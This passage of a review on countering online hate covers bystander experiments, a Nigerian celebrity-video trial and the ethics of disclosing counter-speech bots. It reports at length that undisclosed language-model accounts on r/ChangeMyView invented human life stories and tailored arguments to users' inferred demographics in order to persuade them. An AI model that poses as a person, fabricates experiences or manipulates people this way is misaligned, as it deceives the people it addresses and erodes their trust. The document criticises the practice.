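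*Sanctioning hate*, a conference abstract, describes experiments that point in the opposite direction. Few participants on an online platform objected to hate spontaneously, but they were much more likely to object when they could see that earlier, anonymous participants had done so. Telling people beforehand that hate was inappropriate did not help and, if anything, made them less willing to object. In a further experiment, seeing counter-speech made hate seem less appropriate but did not change how acceptable people thought it was to rebuke someone.

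The abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is weak evidence. One possible reason for the disagreement is that these participants could write an objection on the spot, while those in the UK were predicting what they would do. As in the German forum experiments, other people's example also seems to have worked better than a statement of the norm.

The Dangerous Speech Project, which reviews research on counter-speech, reports a similar pattern in a study of more than 7,500 Facebook comments. People who saw counter-speech below anti-Roma comments were more likely to post in support of Roma people. The people who posted the anti-Roma comments did not change their behaviour, so a researcher who tracked only them would have found no effect.

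A bot is also at a disadvantage because it usually objects alone. Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders’ collective responses set the norm against hate speech*, showed 329 British participants cartoons in which someone shouts racist abuse at a stranger in public. With one bystander present, participants rated the incident as equally harmful whether the bystander objected or stayed silent. With three bystanders, they rated it as less harmful if two objected than if all stayed silent.

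A second experiment with 269 people always included three bystanders and varied how many of them objected, from none to three. Participants gave a lone objector more credit for reducing the harm than someone who objected along with others, but they rated the whole incident as clearly less harmful only when all three objected.

The evidence that only unanimity helps is weaker than the evidence that the number of objectors matters. Two objectors out of three were enough in the first experiment, but a majority had no clear effect in the second (p = 0.10). Zapata and colleagues chose between explanations by comparing statistical models, and the model that counted objectors has a standard error below 0.001, which is implausibly small for 269 people and suggests a problem in the fitting. Most ratings were also at or near the top of the scale, and how harmful people judge a cartoon to be may not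 predict what they do online. If the result does apply online, a single counter-speech bot would achieve little. A developer could run many bots that pose as separate people and all object, but that would be astroturfing.

### Organised counter-speech in Germany

In Germany, groups of real volunteers have objected to online hate together. Members of #ichbinhier ("I am here"), the German branch of a wider counter-speech network, write comments on Facebook. According to Jia and Schumann's summary of work by Friess and colleagues, these comments inspired more deliberative comments than counter-speech by outsiders did. Another group, Reconquista Internet, formed in 2018 to oppose the far-right group Reconquista Germanica, which organised hate on Twitter.

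Garland and colleagues found that counter-speech in political conversations on German Twitter tended to be followed by more counter-speech. Lasser and colleagues, who also studied German Twitter discussions, found that simple opinions and sarcasm were followed by better outcomes than insults. But hate and toxicity rose shortly after these two kinds of reply and were lower only in the longer run. Replies that drew attention to the division between groups were followed by more hate, toxicity and extremism.

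These studies cover whole conversations over several years, which no experiment on counter-speech has done. They can show that objections cluster and that an early rise in hostility does not always last, but they can't establish that one objection caused the next, because people choose where to object. A thread on the front page of a newspaper's account will attract several objectors even if none of them reads the others, and organised volunteers may pick threads they think they can win. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which requires platforms to remove hate speech within set periods, also took effect around the time the organised counter-speakers appeared, so any later fall in hate could be due to the law or to the counter-speakers.

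An organised group is unusually well placed to run an experiment. Its members could list the hateful threads they find each day, toss a coin for each, comment only when it lands heads, and later compare what other people wrote in the two sets of threads.

### Celebrity videos in Nigeria

In the largest experiment on preventing online hate, Jahani and colleagues identified Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked at least two posts attacking one of the country's ethnic groups. They randomly assigned about half of their final sample of 73,136 users to receive a 42-second video as an advertisement between 29 November 2023 and 17 April 2024. In the video, seven Nigerian musicians, actors and comedians asked viewers to stop posting hate toward other ethnic groups because it "contributes to violence and makes us all less safe".

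X's advertising system determined who saw the videos, and they reached only 17,650 people, or 45.8 percent of the treatment group. Those people were shown a video about 52 times on average. Comparing only them with the control group would be misleading, because people who see more advertisements probably also post more. Jahani and colleagues therefore compared the whole treatment group with the control group, and found 2.5 percent fewer hateful posts in the treatment group. If the videos affected only the people who saw them, they reduced those people's hateful posts by about 5.5 percent (2.5 / 0.458).

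| What the researchers measured | Change in the treatment group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts, all users | −2.5% | 0.032 |
| Hateful posts, more active half of users | −4.3% | 0.021 |
| Hateful posts, less active half | −0.8% | 0.50 |
| Hateful posts, half with a lower share of hate | −3.2% | 0.017 |
| Hateful posts, half with a higher share of hate | −1.9% | 0.29 |
| All posts, hateful or not | −4.6% | 0.030 |

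Users had averaged 3.9 hateful posts a month, including reposts, so a 2.5 percent fall means about one fewer per person every ten months. Across some 36,500 people, that is roughly 3,500 fewer hateful posts a month. The campaign cost about 7,500 dollars a month, or around two dollars for each hateful post avoided. These figures are rough because the analysis used logarithms, which give less weight to the heaviest posters.

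Total posting fell at least as much as hateful posting, so the treated users may simply have used X less. Hangartner and colleagues had a similar problem with their empathy messages on Twitter. Less hate is welcome for targets of abuse whatever the reason, but the drop is weak evidence that anyone changed their view of what is acceptable. The p-values are also close to 0.05, and hateful posting in the treatment group was already slightly lower in the last two months before the campaign. Jahani and colleagues think this is because the videos led people to delete old posts, but the two groups might also have begun to diverge by chance.

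The researchers estimate that about 75 percent of the reduction lasted through the following summer, from May to August 2024. They based this figure on how much each user's hateful posting changed during the campaign and how much of that change remained afterwards, not on a comparison of the two groups after the campaign. For example, if a user's monthly count of hateful posts fell by four during the campaign and was still three below its original level in the summer, 75 percent of the change had lasted.

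The equation has no term for whether a user was assigned to the videos, so it measures how long changes of any kind last, including changes in users who started a new job or lost interest in politics. The result applies to the videos only if the changes they caused last as long as other changes. That may be true, but the p-value reported with the figure (below one in a million) is not a test of it.

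### How the researchers measured spillover

Treated users might also have influenced people who never saw the video. To test this, Jahani and colleagues sorted the participants into 4,253 clusters of people who often mentioned one another. They assigned whole clusters to treatment or control, then switched each person's assignment with 18 percent probability. As a result, some untreated people had mostly treated contacts, while others had mostly untreated ones.

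The two groups of untreated people posted about the same amount of hate (p = 0.77). The test was unlikely to detect a spillover, because only about 3 percent of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants. People also replaced about 78 percent of the accounts they reposted from one month to the next.

The researchers then looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often reposted. Random assignment had determined how many of each account's usual reposters were in the treatment group. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience in that group, hateful reposts of its content fell by 2.9 percent among participants (p = 0.019) and by 2.1 percent among everyone else (p = 0.075). The researchers calculated these p-values by simulating the random assignment 10,000 times and counting how often chance alone produced a link as strong.

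The headline figure, a fall of more than half in hateful reposts, is an extrapolation. Jahani and colleagues scaled the effect of one percentage point of audience share up to the shares in their data and got a fall of about 53 percent. If the effects compound, a fall of 2.9 percent per point reaches 53 percent at about 26 points. But the 95 percent interval for one point runs from 0.5 to 5.4 percent, which over 26 points would give a fall of anywhere from 13 to 76 percent.

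A fall of 53 percent is also hard to explain by the small direct effect alone. If a quarter of an account's reposters shared 5.5 percent less hate, the account would lose only about 1.4 percent of its hateful reposts. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system caused the rest of the fall by showing an account's posts to fewer people once some of its regular reposters lost interest. This is plausible for small accounts, and the effects were concentrated among accounts that posted less.

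The researchers couldn't inspect the ranking system, but they did test whether treated users had instead broken chains of reposts, so that people further along never saw the post. If so, the outsiders who still reposted it should more often have done so before the participants did, but the order did not change. As expected, the researchers found no spillover when they applied the same analysis to months before the campaign.

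However, in another check that gave more weight to reposts of the most hateful content when measuring each account's audience, the effect on hateful reposts shrank to 0.9 percent per point and could be due to chance (p = 0.14), though the loss of accounts' former hate reposters remained statistically significant. The spillover is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Why celebrities are not bots

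A counter-speech bot could not easily repeat the Nigerian campaign. The video featured recognisable Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo performers, so many viewers would have seen someone from their own ethnic group beside someone from a group they had insulted. A bot has no career or ethnic group to make its message more persuasive. The video also accused nobody in particular, whereas a reply to a hateful post rebukes the post's author in public.

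The trial doesn't show that fame was necessary, because the researchers did not test the same message from unknown speakers. The control group also saw no unrelated video, so any advertisement shown 52 times might have caused some of the fall in posting. The speakers' standing is still a plausible part of the explanation, because in Siegel and Badaan's experiment in the Gulf, an appeal to shared religion worked consistently only when elites endorsed it.

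The campaign used software to find people who had engaged with hate and repeatedly show them the video. A bot's operator could do the same and leave the persuading to real people.

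## Whether a counter-speech bot must say it is a bot

The celebrities in the Nigerian videos spoke under their own names, whereas a counter-speech bot can pass for a person. A disguised bot might persuade more people than a labeled one, but it misleads readers about what others think. Suppose ten people comment under a hateful post and two of them, or 20 percent, object. If three disguised bots also object, readers see 5 of 13 commenters objecting, or 38 percent, although no real person has changed their mind. Hateful astroturfing also uses fake commenters to make a view look more common than it is.

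It is also uncertain whether a bot gains influence by hiding that it is a bot, since in some experiments labels changed how people saw a bot but not how much it influenced them. The best-known attempt to persuade people with hidden bots took place on a Reddit debating forum and was about opinions in general rather than hate.

### Hidden accounts on r/ChangeMyView

People post an opinion on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users, and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view shifts can award a "delta" to the comment that changed it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team had language models write comments under 1,061 posts and published them from accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary users. The researchers describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they released anonymously.

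The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of comment. For generic comments, the models were given only the post. For personalised ones, they were also given guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style. The software produced 16 drafts for each post, and a model chose one through knockout rounds. A researcher then checked the comment for harmful content.

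Personalised comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time (95 percent interval 13 to 25), generic ones 17 percent (12 to 23) and forum-style ones 9 percent (5 to 14). Human comments earned a delta about 3 percent of the time. Personalising comments by guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics therefore made them barely more persuasive, and copying the forum's style may have made them less so.

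The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks. The researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them, and they don't report doing the same for the human comments. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, which is the worst case, the models' overall rate would fall from about 15 percent to under 7, still more than twice the human rate. The comparison may also be uneven because people chose which posts to answer, and the models skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. The result may not apply to people who post hate because, unlike them, users of this forum had asked for counter-arguments.

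None of the accounts disclosed that they were bots, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this helped. An account labelled as a bot might have done just as well with the same arguments.

Many of the comments contained invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces comments from a supposed survivor of statutory rape, a supposed Black man criticising Black Lives Matter and a supposed worker at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. In a reply preserved by the AI Incident Database, the researchers maintained that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". If The Decoder's description is right, a human check meant to stop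 harmful comments let through an attack on disabled people, which should worry anyone planning to rely on such checks for a counter-speech bot.

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not tell its moderators about the experiment until March 2025. The CMV Mod Team (2025) informed users on 26 April. The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission, and asked the university to advise against publication. They also objected that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

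According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the commission had already called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews, but it considered the risks minimal and did not oppose publication.

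Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers had written that no user suspected AI, but Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Both could be true, since a platform can see patterns in an account's activity that readers can't.

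The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy of the draft, so the persuasion rates remain public, but others don't have the data to check them.

### Disclosure law and platform rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious (quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). A charity that built a counter-speech bot and ran it under its own name would count as a provider.

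The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems covered. A single exchange can count as an interaction, even if the AI system starts it. People must receive notice that they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, and a hidden watermark or a line in the terms of service is not enough. The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose whom they act for, so a recipient of counter-speech might learn that a ministry or campaign group was behind it. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

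Some counter-speech would escape this duty:

- Simple automatic replies that don't use AI fall outside the Act. This would probably include a program that posts a fixed message whenever it finds a certain slur. The disguised Reddit bot is harder to place, because it assembled stock phrases but used machine learning to choose its targets.
- People may send AI-written replies without a notice if they have properly reviewed them and are themselves the main party to the exchange. The 2024 experiment on X, in which people checked and posted the model's replies, might qualify.
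- Systems developed and used only for scientific research are exempt, though research ethics and data protection law still apply. An experiment like the one in Zurich might therefore still be lawful under the Act without labels.

Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-written when they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This requirement could apply to a bot that posts its own messages about tolerance instead of replying to hate.

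Platform rules can be stricter than the law. X's *About automated account labels* states, "Our Automation rules require these accounts to display labels". X's *Automation rules* also tell developers not to "Spam or bother users, or otherwise send them unsolicited messages", and a checklist in its *Developer Agreement* includes the question, "For interactions, did the user explicitly request it?" Hardly anyone who posts a slur has asked for a reply from a counter-speech bot, so even a labelled one would probably break X's rules unless X ran it or gave permission.

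Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced on 25 March 2026 that "bots must wear name tags" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts using permitted automation carry an "App" label, which Reddit planned to show on profiles from 31 March (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Individual forums can set stricter rules, as r/ChangeMyView does. The 2019 bot, which was disguised and used a bought account, would now break Reddit's labelling rules.

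People who run hateful bots have little reason to obey disclosure rules, so these rules restrict counter-speech bots more than hateful ones unless platforms find and remove undisclosed bots.

### Arguments over disguise

The Zurich researchers argued that they had to disguise their bots to make the study realistic. Participants in earlier persuasion studies were often paid and knew they were being observed, and the researchers said disclosure would have made their own study "unfeasible". At most, this justifies hiding a bot during an experiment, because a bot in everyday use has no experimental results that disclosure could distort. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method harms no unwitting users, but it can't show how the original posters would have reacted to the AI's comments.

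A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article drew on the ethicist Sissela Bok to propose a compromise in which researchers would ask a community, in general terms, whether it would accept some deceptive posts for research, without revealing when or where they would appear. The reader expected most members to refuse, but researchers would then at least know they lacked consent.

Another defence of not disclosing the bot is that a polite reply is a modest intervention. The disguised Reddit bot asked people to be civil, whereas a bot in the Zurich experiment claimed to have survived a rape. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent is "low risk", though she was criticising the Zurich experiment.

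A mild reprimand can depend on deception more than a forceful argument does. Readers can judge an argument about teachers' pay on its merits, whoever wrote it. But a message saying that most people in the forum avoid hurtful language is persuasive partly because it seems to come from a member. If a bot wrote it, readers are misled about part of what makes it persuasive.

A defender could argue that if most members dislike abuse but keep quiet, a hidden bot's message could be true and bring readers' beliefs closer to the facts. A labelled bot could do the same by reporting a survey of members.

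The most serious argument for disguise is that it could spare people abuse. The benefit of disguise is the additional hate that a hidden bot would prevent compared with a labelled one, and none of the field experiments on Twitter, Reddit and X compared the two directly. Even the total effect of a disguised bot seems small. The disguised Reddit bot's targets made about one fewer attack per 170 comments after its disapproving message, assuming the bot caused the whole decrease. If a labelled bot had half that effect, disguise would prevent one further attack in about 340 comments.

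The argument against disguising bots is that it reduces trust. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on r/ChangeMyView would still believe that they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Disguised bots would also hurt human counter-speakers, because hateful users who know that some of their critics are bots can dismiss any critic as one. Defenders of disguise can reply that people already suspect bots everywhere, but if so, a bot gains little by posing as a person.

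Letting counter-speech bots pose as people also sets a precedent for bots that serve any other cause. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) criticised the belief that good intentions excuse researchers from their duties to participants. The same objection applies to people who run bots, because a government could use disguised bots to attack its critics and call it a campaign against hate.

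Although hateful operators will hide their bots whether or not counter-speech bots do, a platform that allowed hidden bots for good causes would have to decide which causes were good, and it could no longer remove an account simply for being a hidden bot. The Zurich researchers urged platforms to develop better detection and transparency measures, which would catch accounts like theirs. The case for disguise is therefore weak for a bot in permanent use, and somewhat stronger for a short experiment that a forum's moderators have approved.

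### Alternatives to a disguised bot

Platforms and campaigners can oppose hate openly in at least three ways. The table compares them with a disguised bot, using the closest field evidence for each.

| Approach | Whose objection readers see | Closest field evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised bot | An invented person's | Fewer personal attacks on Reddit, in a study without random assignment |
| Labelled platform bot | The platform's | No clear change after private talks with open chatbots on Reddit |
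| AI tool for human counter-speakers | A real person's | No clear advantage for AI-written replies over fixed messages on X |
| Message from known people | Their own | 2.5 percent fewer hateful posts in Nigeria |

Readers can't mistake a labelled platform bot's replies for public opinion, and the bot can truthfully state the platform's rules or how many users have reported a post. The platform can also exempt it from a ban on unsolicited replies. But readers may feel, as some did with Civilbot, that they needn't object because the bot has replied. A platform could reduce that risk by having its bot ask readers to respond, though this might also lead a crowd to target the person who wrote the post.

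A tool that helps people write counter-speech does not inflate the apparent number of objectors, provided that they post as themselves. The Civilbot interviews suggest that some potential counter-speakers would welcome facts and examples from AI but not a machine that speaks on their behalf. With a writing tool, angry replies would still go to the person who posted. Experienced volunteers may want other help, such as finding threads where nobody has yet objected.

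AI-written counter-speech can be dishonest even when a person reviews it. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment, but the life stories in them were still false. To use an AI writing tool honestly, people would have to mean what they posted and tell only their own stories. Even then, a volunteer who could answer 20 posts a day might answer 200 with the tool, making a small group look much larger to anyone who reads many threads. Some forums would also object. For example, r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI-generated content as well as bots.

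Munger, and later Siegel and Badaan, had to fake social standing for their accounts. A respected cleric or footballer already has that standing and could make the same appeals openly. Such speakers may be hardest to recruit in communities where hostility is the norm, because they would be risking their own reputations.
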